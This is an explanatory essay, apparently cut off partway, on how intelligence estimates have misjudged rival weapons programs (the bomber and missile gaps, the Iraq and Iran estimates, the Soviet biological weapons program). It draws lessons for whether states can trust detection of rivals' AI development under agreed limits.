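# Missed and Imagined Weapons Programs, and Trust in Intelligence on Rival AI Development

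## What an intelligence estimate is and how it can be wrong

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment by a state's intelligence services about something they cannot observe directly, such as the size of a rival's weapons program. Governments ask for estimates because rivals conceal their most important work, and the estimates can influence decisions to go to war, sign a treaty or build weapons in response. Several well-known estimates were badly wrong, either because the services reported weapons that did not exist or because they missed real ones.

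Artificial intelligence now raises the same difficulty. A state that accepts a limit on its AI development, whether by treaty or on its own, has to believe that it would notice if a rival broke or ignored that limit. That belief can rest partly on physical facts, since advanced AI needs many specialized chips, and the data centers that house them are large and use a lot of electricity. It probably also rests on memories of how well the state's intelligence services judged Soviet missiles or Iraqi laboratories. There is little direct evidence of how much those memories matter, so the argument from old weapons to AI relies on inference.

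### From secret sources to a written judgment

The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) includes a guide to intelligence work for general readers. The British government appointed the committee, chaired by Lord Butler, to examine what its intelligence services had believed about Iraq and other countries. Analysts rely mainly on three kinds of secret source. Imagery, much of it from satellites and aircraft, shows buildings, roads and vehicles. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications, and human intelligence comes from agents and informants. Both can reveal people's plans, which photographs seldom do. Specialized instruments can also detect radiation from nuclear material, chemical traces leaking from a plant, or the heat of a missile test. Analysts add diplomatic reports and published material.

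In arms control, "national technical means" are a state's own satellites and sensors, used to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. These tools have limits. The committee judged that UN inspectors on the ground in Iraq between 1991 and 1998 in many ways surpassed anything national intelligence agencies could do.

Collected reports must be checked and interpreted before they amount to a judgment. The agency that runs an informant must first ask whether he had access to what he describes, whether he understood it, whether he wants money and whether someone is feeding him falsehoods. His words often arrive at second or third hand. Analysts then work out what the material means. This takes people who know the subject, and a service may not realize that it has none. During the Second World War, the main British rocket expert declared that the object visible on German test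 stands could not be a rocket. He knew only solid-powder rockets, and one of that size was not feasible. The Germans had built the V-2 with a liquid-fuel engine, and Britain had no experts on those.

The last stage is assessment. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes most of the government's assessments, compares analysis to fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw, and assessment to understanding the whole picture when some pieces are missing. Assessors can fill those gaps with what they expect to see. Butler's committee warned that they readily accept reports that fit their existing picture and hold reports that contradict it to a stricter standard. Agreement between sources can also mislead. If an agent reports that a factory has started work and a satellite image shows trucks moving around it, the two seem to confirm each other, but the agent's report may be based only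 on seeing the same trucks.

An intelligence briefing can go well beyond its evidence. Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. An officer reporting on a reconnaissance flight says that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, that it is almost certainly military, and that the other side could lengthen the runway and make the airfield a base for strategic bombers, and possibly will. The photographs show the runway, but everything after that is judgment, and the last claim is a guess about a decision the other side may not have made.

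In the United States the most formal product of this work is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint written judgment of all the intelligence agencies on one question. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an NIE on Iranian nuclear work whose main judgments the government released, opens by describing the procedure. Senior officials, members of Congress or the council itself request an estimate. A council officer circulates the questions the estimate should answer, one or more analysts write a draft, and agency representatives go through the text line by line. The heads of the agencies approve the result before it goes to the president. The process normally takes at least several months. Since the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq, the agencies that collect the intelligence must also submit formal assessments of how credible their own sources are.

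Britain's counterpart is the report of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). The committee dates from 1936 and includes the heads of the intelligence agencies and officials from the policy departments. The Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes the reports, and the committee endorses them.

The Iran estimate shows how much an estimate can depend on information that arrives before the deadline. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study of that estimate, recounts that by early June 2007 the near-final draft essentially repeated the 2005 position that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Then new information came in, and the council reviewed its work. The November 2007 version opened with the judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003.

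### Capability, forecast and confidence

A state's capability is what it could do, and its intention is what it has decided to do. Butler's committee adopted a definition under which a state has a weapons capability when it has the knowledge, facilities and raw materials to make the weapon, even if it has made none. In 2007 the US agencies judged with high confidence that Iran could eventually produce nuclear weapons if it chose to, but said they did not know whether it intended to.

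Capabilities leave traces such as buildings and purchases, but intentions, as Jervis (2010) observes in *Why Intelligence Fails*, often exist in only a few heads and can change fast. Jervis, a political scientist, examined for the CIA its failure to foresee the Iranian revolution. In September 1962, the US agencies argued in a special estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba, although the first had already arrived. A contributor to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks this among the greatest blunders in US intelligence history. Kent's own explanation was that the estimators could not believe that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would make such a mistake.

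Intention matters most when a technology is dual-use, meaning it has both permitted and forbidden uses. A fermenter looks the same in a photograph whether it makes vaccine or anthrax. The problem is sharper for data centers because the same chips can run both a permitted program and a forbidden one within a day.

Estimators also mix counts of what exists today with forecasts of what will exist in five years. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the Soviet armed forces, records errors in both. When Khrushchev declared in January 1960 that his forces numbered 3,624,000, the current NIE put them at 4,325,000, so the estimators had miscounted men already in uniform. A forecast can also be wrong because the rival has not yet settled its plans. Garthoff adds that US estimators treated Soviet plans as fixed and almost never allowed for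 the chance that Soviet programs were partly a response to American ones. That assumption would be at least as risky for AI, where each developer watches the others and adjusts.

Estimators qualify a judgment by stating its likelihood and their confidence in it. Likelihood is the chance that the judgment is true. The ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the US Director of National Intelligence's rules for all the intelligence agencies, defines "unlikely" as a chance of 20 to 45 percent, "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. The scale runs from 1 to 99 percent, so it has no term for certainty in either direction. Confidence describes the evidence behind the judgment. In the National Intelligence Council's usage, high confidence generally means good information or a question that allows a solid answer, moderate confidence means credible information without enough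 corroboration, and low confidence means doubtful or fragmentary information.

The rules forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse the two, and analysts have trouble with them too. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, argue that the two measures are distinct but not fully independent. They say it makes no sense, for example, to call an invasion almost certain while having low confidence in that judgment. They also report that the agencies used confidence levels in the 2002 estimate on Iraq without defining them, and that years of later guidance did not end the confusion.

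These conventions affect what counts as an error. If analysts call something 70 percent likely and it turns out false, they may still have judged well, because they allowed a 30 percent chance of that outcome. High confidence does not guarantee that a judgment is correct. In 2005 the US agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had stopped its weapons program before the 2005 judgment, and they conceded that it seemed less determined than they had thought.

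### Four kinds of error

Jervis separates two meanings of intelligence failure. An estimate can turn out to be wrong, or the work behind it can fall short of what a competent service should have done. These don't always occur together, since careful analysts with poor information can be wrong and careless ones can be right by luck. The first kind of failure matters more to a government deciding whether to rely on its intelligence services, and it takes four forms.

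| Error | What is true | What intelligence reports | A historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | The program exists | No program | Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment of uranium before the 1991 Gulf War, a hidden branch of a nuclear weapons program that Western services knew of but underestimated |
| False alarm | No program exists | A program | Iraqi chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in 2002 |
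| Underestimate | The program exists | A program smaller or slower than the real one | Soviet biological weapons work, whose full scale Western services did not grasp |
| Overestimate | The program exists | A program larger or faster than the real one | The "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, in which the US services expected far more Soviet aircraft and missiles than the Soviet Union built |

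The Soviet Union did have long-range bombers and was developing intercontinental missiles at the time of the bomber and missile gaps. American estimators got the size and the forecast of these programs wrong. People often recall the gaps as imaginary threats, like Iraq's weapons programs in 2002, but the difference matters for AI. To police a ban on some kind of AI development, a state needs to know whether a rival's project exists at all. Policing a cap on computing power requires measuring projects the state may already know about, and for that the gaps are a closer guide than Iraq.

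Which category a case falls into depends on how the program is defined. In 2007 the US agencies specified in a footnote that "nuclear weapons program" meant weapon design and covert uranium work, and excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment. Treverton describes how readers overlooked the footnote in the uproar that followed, although the civil enrichment was what worried the White House. The category also depends on the date. If the 2007 judgment was right, the agencies came close to a false alarm in 2005 about a program that had been real two years earlier.

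Two rates describe how prone a service is to mistakes about whether a program exists. The detection probability is the chance that it reports a program that exists. The false-alarm rate is the chance that it reports a program when there is none. With the same evidence, a service can usually improve one rate only by worsening the other. If it reports on weaker signs, it catches more real programs but also accuses more innocent rivals. Cold War estimators leaned toward reporting because, as Garthoff describes their reasoning, underestimating the gravest threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only buy too much insurance.

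Famous failures show which errors are possible, but we can't calculate these rates from them. As Jervis points out, studying only failures leaves out the successes needed for comparison, and nobody has a good count of how many estimates were made or how many were wrong.

### Trust in a warning and trust in an all-clear

A warning is an intelligence report that a rival has a certain program, and an all-clear is a report that no such program has been found. Trust in detection is how far a government believes what its services tell it about hidden programs. It includes trust in warnings and trust in all-clears, and a government can lose one and keep the other.

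Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service investigates a hundred suspicions of forbidden work, of which twenty are well founded. The government believes its service catches eighteen of the twenty and raises false alarms on four of the other eighty. It then learns of a scandal. If the scandal is a string of false alarms, the government now thinks the service raises them on twenty-four of the eighty. If it is a serious miss, the government now thinks the service catches only ten of the twenty.

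| What the government believes | Warnings that are right | All-clears that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Before any scandal | 18 of 22 (82%) | 76 of 78 (97%) |
| After false alarms | 18 of 42 (43%) | 56 of 58 (97%) |
| After a miss | 10 of 14 (71%) | 76 of 86 (88%) |

After the false alarms, a warning is more likely to be wrong than right, but an all-clear is almost as reliable as before, because a service that raises false alarms too readily is still unlikely to miss a real program. After the miss, warnings also become somewhat less reliable, but the all-clears change more. About one in nine is now false, compared with one in thirty-nine before.

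A state in an agreement to limit AI would rely on all-clears most of the time, since each year without a report of cheating gives it a reason to keep its own promise. It would rely on warnings when it had to accuse a rival and persuade others to act. The memory of the false alarm about Iraq's weapons in 2002 should therefore mainly damage a state's ability to act on evidence of cheating, and the memory of the failure to detect the extent of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 should mainly damage its willingness to sign. But governments may not separate the two kinds of error. An official who remembers one scandal may decide that the intelligence services know nothing, and a service criticized for a false alarm may demand stronger evidence before it reports again, which would make its all-clears actually less reliable.

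Intelligence services sometimes assure governments that they would detect a threat in time. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German estimates, includes a 1969 report on India by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). The committee had seen no preparations for a nuclear test and told ministers that they could expect six months' warning of a test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale test underground. India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, and no warning came. The JIC had qualified its assurance, however, by adding that India could set off a device at short notice merely to demonstrate its ability, and could probably conceal the preparations for some time.

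## Declassified estimates against later counts: the bomber and missile gaps

The CIA and the State Department have released many of the American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles from the 1950s, and comparing them with later counts shows how far a forecast can miss. The US agencies first forecast several hundred intercontinental bombers that the Soviet Union never built, and then several hundred intercontinental missiles sooner than it had them. The last two digits of a National Intelligence Estimate's (NIE's) number usually give its year, so NIE 11-4-57 dates from 1957. An SNIE is a special estimate written outside the regular series.

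### From ten aircraft to seven hundred

At the Moscow May Day parade of 1954, the Soviet Union showed a new four-engine jet bomber, which Western analysts called the Bison. It seemed close to the American B-52. At another Moscow display in 1955, Soviet pilots flew what were apparently the same ten Bisons around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers counted at least twenty. According to CIA's history of the episode, *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, which dates this display to Aviation Day in one passage and May Day in another, analysts inferred that up to forty existed, because some of any air force's planes are unfit to fly on a given day. The ten were probably every Bison the Soviets had built, so the estimate was up to four times too high before analysts forecast any future production.

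In July 1955 the Soviets displayed three examples of a second heavy bomber, the turboprop Bear, and analysts concluded that a large buildup had begun. NIE 11-56, issued in March 1956, estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears that January and would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by the middle of 1959. To go from 75 aircraft to 700 in three and a half years, Soviet factories would have had to deliver about fifteen heavy bombers a month, even with no losses, and nobody had seen them do so. The agencies explained that they had combined the available intelligence with their views of what Soviet industry could produce and what force the Soviet Union would need. They assumed that Soviet leaders would have to rely mainly on aircraft to attack the United States until 1959, and would therefore build many.

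In 1954, before the display, the agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. It built fewer than 100 Bisons in all, so this forecast was nearly right, and the new information from the display made later forecasts worse. Analysts had expected Soviet designers to develop a jet heavy bomber in stages, and when one appeared early they inferred a crash program.

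NIE 11-56 rested on little evidence, and its foreword acknowledged the uncertainty. It warned that the Soviet Union might decide to concentrate on guided missiles, as it later did, and that the estimate could not say with confidence that the Soviets would have the forces it described. The conclusions gave figures of 400 Bisons and 300 Bears without repeating that warning.

Pilots of the U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain between June 20 and July 10, 1956, five of them over the Soviet Union. The Air Force was then claiming that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, and according to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* the photographs proved it wrong. The forecasts took longer to come down. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by a White House aide, compares the 1957 and 1958 estimates. In the 1957 estimate, more than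 a year after the first U-2 photographs, the agencies still expected 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. The Army and the Joint Staff thought this too high, and the Navy accepted only the bottom of the range. The Air Force held that the figures covered bombers alone, which implied a still larger fleet once tankers were added. The 1958 estimate lowered the forecast for 1960 to between 100 and 200. Garthoff credits the change to the CIA's detailed study of Soviet aircraft plants, which drew on U-2 photographs and other technical intelligence.

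| Estimate | Forecast of Soviet heavy bombers | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (1954) | About 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built |
| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | 700 Bisons and Bears by mid-1959 | Never more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 fitted as tankers |
| NIE 11-4-57 (November 1957) | 400–600 in 1960, tankers included | The same |
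| NIE 11-4-58 (December 1958) | 100–200 in 1960, tankers included | The same |

### Five hundred missiles and four

By 1958 alarm over Soviet missiles had replaced the smaller alarm over bombers. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, call the Soviet missile program the most critical and elusive problem of the agency's first twenty years of strategic research. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful flight test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Until spring 1957 the US agencies had expected the first working Soviet ICBM force, defined as ten missiles ready for use, in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. After Sputnik they moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic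 Missiles*. Garthoff calls the reaction somewhat panicked.

In the special estimate of December 1957, whose figures later made the episode famous, CIA (1957) and the other agencies wrote that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after its first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. Counting from the agencies' own starting dates, it would have had 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962. In 1961 it had four. The agencies wrote that the missiles "could probably be produced" at that rate, referring to Soviet industrial capacity, but later readers, and to some extent later estimators, took this as a forecast of what Soviet leaders would do.

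By early 1960 the agencies were trying to answer that second question by calculation. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), a published text of NIE 11-8-59, shows the method. Estimators assumed an accuracy and reliability for the Soviet missile, then calculated how many missiles an attacker would need to be fairly sure of crippling American bomber bases and missile sites. The result was 400 to 500 on launchers in mid-1961. They judged that only a crash program could supply so many, saw no sign of one, and settled on 140 to 200. The Army and Navy chose the bottom of that range, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force chose the top. The Air Force expected 640 by mid-1963.

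Six months later, in NIE 11-8-60, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960, published by the State Department), the agencies conceded that the targeting calculation varied too much with its assumptions to be any guide to Soviet goals. They had no direct evidence of the rate of missile production, and they could not positively identify any operational launching sites or training of missile troops. Instead of a forecast, they drew up three illustrative programs, and each agency endorsed the one it found most plausible. The director of the CIA chose the program that led to 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the corresponding figures for mid-1961 as 150, 200 and 50.

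| Estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBMs | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57 (December 1957) | 500 possible by mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 4 in 1961 |
| NIE 11-4-58 (December 1958) | 500 possible in 1962, perhaps in 1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| NIE 11-8-59 (February 1960) | 140–200 on launchers in mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | Mid-1963: Army and Navy 200, CIA 400, Air Force 700 | No more than 209, the level at which the force stood still in 1963–65 |
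| NIE 11-8/1-61 (September 1961) | 10–25 launchers at that date; the Air Force thought about 50 | 4 in 1961 |

The Army and Navy came closest each time, and their figure for mid-1961 was still more than ten times too high.

The public heard larger numbers. Joseph Alsop, a widely read columnist, wrote that the Soviet Union would have well over a thousand ICBMs by the early 1960s, against about 130 American ones. An employee of the NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, recalled press reports that the Soviets had hundreds of operational launchers when the United States had none. He also recalled that John Kennedy made the gap a major issue in the 1960 presidential campaign and blamed the Eisenhower administration for it.

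### Why photographs did not settle the question at first

U-2 photographs had shown that the bomber estimates were too high, but they could not do the same for the missile estimates. A bomber force needs long runways and large factories, and analysts knew where many of these were. Nobody in the West knew where the Soviets would put ICBMs or what a finished site would look like. The U-2s had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when the overflights ended in May 1960, after Soviet air defenses shot one down. Anyone who believed in a large missile force could still argue that it was in the areas no one had photographed.

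The agencies disagreed about what it meant that they had found nothing. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence pointed against a large force, and that his colleagues overestimated because they dismissed this evidence as insufficient. The agencies also disagreed about why the Soviets had nearly stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch of 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the missile worked and was being deployed, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought the missile was in trouble.

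A rough calculation shows how much weight the empty photographs deserved. In 1961 the agencies estimated eight launchers to a complex, so a force of 200 would have filled twenty-five complexes. Suppose the U-2 had covered only a tenth of the likely ground (an invented figure) and the Soviets had placed their complexes without regard to its routes. The chance that the U-2 missed all twenty-five would be 0.9 to the 25th power, or about 7 percent. If there were only two complexes, the chance would be 81 percent. Finding nothing, even with thin coverage, was therefore strong evidence against hundreds of launchers, though it could not rule out a handful.

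The calculation holds only if analysts could recognize a complex and the Soviets had not chosen locations to avoid the flights. In 1960 the agencies could be sure of neither. A government looking for a rival's hidden data centers would face the same two doubts. Searching more ground makes a failure to find anything stronger evidence that nothing is there, but only slightly if analysts don't know what a disguised site looks like.

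Both problems eased in 1961. The Corona satellites, which took photographs from orbit and dropped the film back to earth, had returned their first pictures in August 1960 and could cover areas that no U-2 had reached. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the declassified text of NIE 11-8/1-61, records what analysts learned. Launch installations at the Soviet test range closely resembled the sites in the field, so analysts knew what to look for. They had wrongly believed that medium-range missiles were deployed in mobile units, but found them at fixed sites. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

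Analysts found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes in the photographs. They had already suspected three of the five locations, but many other places they had suspected turned out to hold nothing. The new estimate was 10 to 25 launchers. The upper figure allowed for a few complexes in places the cameras had missed, but these now added a dozen or so launchers instead of hundreds. The Air Force dissented again. It put the current force at about 50 and expected about 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 75 to 125.

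Popular accounts sometimes say this estimate got the number of Soviet missiles exactly right. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes the former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg, who remembered that the agencies had counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs in 1961, compared with about forty American ones. The estimate's published text gives a range of 10 to 25 and no exact count.

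Garthoff ranks satellite photography above all other sources and judges that espionage in these years yielded much less than technical collection. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, began to spy for Britain and the United States in 1961, and Gresham, a popular historian, writes that some of his material went into the September estimate. Penkovsky supplied a large quantity of secret Soviet military writing, which helped analysts understand how Soviet officers thought about war and could shed light on intentions in a way that a photograph of a launch pad could not.

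### Why the numbers ran high

The Air Force stood to gain most from a Soviet bomber or missile threat, since it would operate most of the weapons that Congress bought in response. It gave the highest figures year after year, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This pattern is good evidence that service interests colored the estimates, but those interests do not explain the whole error. The State Department had no missiles to buy and still sided with the higher figures in 1960. The CIA, which Garthoff considers the agency least influenced by such interests, put the mid-1961 force at 150, much nearer to the Air Force's 200 than to the Army and Navy's 50. The Air Force also believed that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority, and it repeated this argument in most estimates on the subject for thirty years. Because that belief and the Air Force's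 budget interests both favored high figures, the documents cannot be used to separate their effects.

The miscount of Soviet troops that Khrushchev exposed in January 1960 suggests that the services could exaggerate without much deliberate intent. When the CIA pressed them to justify their figures, they often could not. The Air Force had concentrated on counting aircraft and the Navy on counting ships, and neither had looked hard at how many men served in support units. The agencies revised the estimate and accepted Khrushchev's total as "substantially correct."

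Soviet deception only partly explains the American overestimates. The air display was a ruse, and the agencies noted in 1961 that Soviet propagandists had worked hard to suggest great ICBM strength. But Khrushchev told the truth about his troops while letting the world believe in missiles he did not have, so a rule of distrusting whatever a rival claims would have failed in one of the two cases. The pilots made ten aircraft look like twenty, but the estimate of 700 also depended on what American analysts assumed.

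Electoral politics explains the intensity of the public argument better than it explains the estimates. The agencies gave the figure of 500 Soviet missiles in a secret paper almost three years before the 1960 election, under Eisenhower, whom the gap embarrassed. Kennedy and the press spread a claim that people inside the government had already made.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* concludes that the agency's earlier analysts made "reasonable, although erroneous estimates". The agency is judging itself, but the August 1960 text partly supports that verdict, since analysts admitted there that they had no production figures. Honest uncertainty does not explain the direction of the error, though. British intelligence worked from much the same raw material and estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, although for most of the period it did poorly on the medium-range missiles that threatened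 Britain itself. The difference between the British and American estimates therefore came largely from what analysts assumed.

US agencies overestimated the weapons that could reach the United States but underestimated those that could reach only Europe and Asia. They expected the Soviet medium jet bomber force to level off at about 700 aircraft, but it grew to more than twice that. In 1960 they thought the Soviet Union wanted 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. They raised the figure in 1961, 1962 and 1963, and the force peaked at 709. A wish to inflate the threat would not explain these low estimates. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival has one's own priorities. Americans put the intercontinental contest first and considered forces facing Europe "peripheral," but Soviet planners did not, because American bombers and missiles were based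 close to their borders.

The declassified texts establish the size of all these errors fairly well, although the later counts are themselves mostly American, and the corrected bomber figures come from later NIEs. They reveal much less about why anyone believed the forecasts. John Eisenhower's memorandum shows that White House staff knew the bomber numbers were falling, but it does not record whether the president had ever accepted the higher ones. The texts also don't explain why the bomber and missile gaps became famous while other errors of the decade did not. Garthoff lists several that he finds had no important influence on policy. The agencies underestimated the size of the Soviet army in the early 1950s, underestimated uranium-235 production, and overestimated the growth of the submarine fleet. People remember the mistakes that became public quarrels, so a government's memory of its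 intelligence services' record is selective.

### The 1960s underestimates and Wohlstetter's charge

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, accused the CIA of chronically underestimating Soviet military power. He argued that American forecasts had been too high during the missile gap but were too low afterward, and that year after year the Soviet Union had deployed more missiles than predicted. The estimates for ICBMs support his argument.

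| Estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-63 (October 1963) | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| NIE 11-8-64 (October 1964) | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| NIE 11-8-65 (October 1965) | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| NIE 11-8-66 (October 1966) | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force's 1964 dissent, which allowed for 600 to 900 launchers by mid-1970, was too low. Satellites gave accurate counts of missiles already in place, and forecasts for the next year or two were also accurate. The estimators erred in their five-year forecasts, which required guessing how many missiles Soviet leaders would eventually deploy. They assumed that a force large enough to deter an American attack would satisfy Moscow, although the United States, with the same aim, had decided to deploy more than 1,000 ICBMs. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*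 attributes the error to analysts' failure to recognize what sacrifices the Soviet leadership would accept to match or pass the American deployments.

Garthoff traces these low forecasts to the theory about deterrence. Estimators may also have been overcorrecting for the missile gap, but the texts he cites show no sign of embarrassment about 1957. Forecasters in both the 1950s and the 1960s made the mistake of reasoning from what a sensible rival ought to want, though in the 1960s they supposed it would want less.

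Several facts count against the word "chronically." In the late 1960s, when they were underestimating Soviet ICBMs, the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union might deploy as many as 7,000 launchers for shooting down missiles. Instead, it signed a treaty in 1972, and a 1974 protocol limited each side to 100. This outcome is an imperfect test of the forecast because the treaty changed what the Soviets could build. The American-Soviet agreement of 1972 that froze ICBM launchers likewise held down the count for the 1970s. Whether the Soviet Union appeared to be pulling ahead also depended on whether analysts counted launchers or warheads. It passed the United States in ICBM launchers in 1969, but the United States was fitting several warheads to each missile and still led in 1980 by 9,200 warheads to 6,000.

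The strongest evidence against Wohlstetter's conclusion is what happened when critics acted on it. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside experts with harder-line views of Soviet aims, known as Team B, see the classified evidence and write a competing estimate. Garthoff, a former CIA estimator who was critical of the exercise, finds that virtually all of the panel's criticisms proved wrong. The panel expected the Soviets to have 500 of a new bomber, the Backfire, by 1984, and they had 235. It described a relentless military buildup just when Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of spending. In his account, the low forecasts of the 1960s had added to the general alarm about Soviet strength that led to the panel, so the earlier underestimates contributed to the later overestimates.

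Team B also worried that the Soviets might have found a way to detect submarines without listening for them, and it treated the absence of intelligence about such work as a reason for more concern. The threat never appeared. In 1960, by contrast, the Army had wanted its colleagues to count a lack of evidence against the existence of a large missile force. Officials who reason as Team B did would not believe any report that a rival had no secret program, however much ground the satellites had covered, so it would be very hard to persuade them to accept a limit on AI that depended on such reports.

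## Defectors and archives: the Soviet biological weapons program

Satellite photographs ended the argument over Soviet missiles because analysts had learned what a launch site looked like. They could not settle the question of biological weapons in the same way. Western governments suspected for decades that the Soviet Union was making these weapons, but learned how large the program was only after two of its senior scientists defected, one in 1989 and one in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, for most of two decades. It had signed the treaty in April 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975.

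### Biopreparat

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, but by the late 1960s the effort was faltering. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) cites one insider's claim that commanders considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unimportant. Soviet biologists were also far behind their Western counterparts, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who kept genetics out of research and teaching until 1964.

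Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted money to catch up with Western scientists, who were learning to alter genes. According to Zilinskas, he probably told Soviet leaders that the Americans would use the new methods to make weapons. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that nobody would pay for ten drugs, but that offering one weapon would win full support. The leaders approved a new program sometime between 1969 and 1971, while governments were discussing a ban on biological weapons.

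According to *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999), the Politburo set up the organization that became known as Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974. Officially, its institutes and factories did civilian biotechnology and made pharmaceuticals, but civilian work never took up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. Under a program code-named Ferment, its scientists tried to make bacteria resistant to several antibiotics, and hybrids that would release a virus when an antibiotic killed the bacterium. The Ministry of Defense kept its own older institutes running, and one of its directorates set Biopreparat's tasks.

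Milton Leitenberg, who with Zilinskas wrote the fullest history of the program, describes its cover stories in lecture slides published by the University of Maryland. Local people were told that an institute did civilian work. Anyone who learned that it handled dangerous germs was told that it was preparing defenses against a biological attack, which the treaty allows. Only employees with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance. Many others must have guessed, and a leading Biopreparat scientist later said that only a baby could have failed to understand.

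Published estimates of the program's size disagree. Davis counts 52 Biopreparat sites, some of them only workshops and garages. He thinks Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 in the military institutes. Leitenberg lists five main institutes and about forty other facilities. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes the military part as the larger and more important one, which does not fit Davis's staff numbers.

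The production figures are even looser. Davis credits each of at least nine sites with a capacity of hundreds of tons. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, estimate that the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Both figures describe what factories could have made in a war. Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union actually stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Davis asserts that the Soviet capacity dwarfed the abandoned American program, but his numbers alone cannot support the comparison, because he gives no time period for his Soviet tonnage and also writes that American plants could make 650 tons of agent a month before 1969.

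### What Western services knew before 1989

US intelligence did detect signs of the program. In 1945 American forces captured two German intelligence officers who had collected information on Soviet germ research from prisoners of war, and both men talked freely. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, said in Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that he believes the CIA showed him a satellite photograph of a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1963, and that the agency had been watching the place without being sure what went on there. In 1986 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency made its suspicions public in a booklet, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*. It stated that the United States had monitored the Soviet program for decades and had seen no reduction since the treaty took effect.

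| Question | The Defense Intelligence Agency's public account in 1986 | What later evidence indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Did an offensive program exist? | Yes, in violation of the treaty | Yes, as the Russian president admitted in 1992 |
| Who ran it? | The Ministry of Defense, whose Chemical Troops oversaw weapons development | The Ministry of Defense, through a separate directorate, with dozens of nominally civilian Biopreparat sites |
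| Which agents had it developed? | Anthrax, tularemia, plague, cholera and several toxins, including fungal ones | Anthrax, tularemia, plague, smallpox and several others, but no production of fungal toxins |
| Did it use genetic engineering? | Yes, under the Ministry of Defense | Yes, in Biopreparat above all, though the stockpile held no altered strains |

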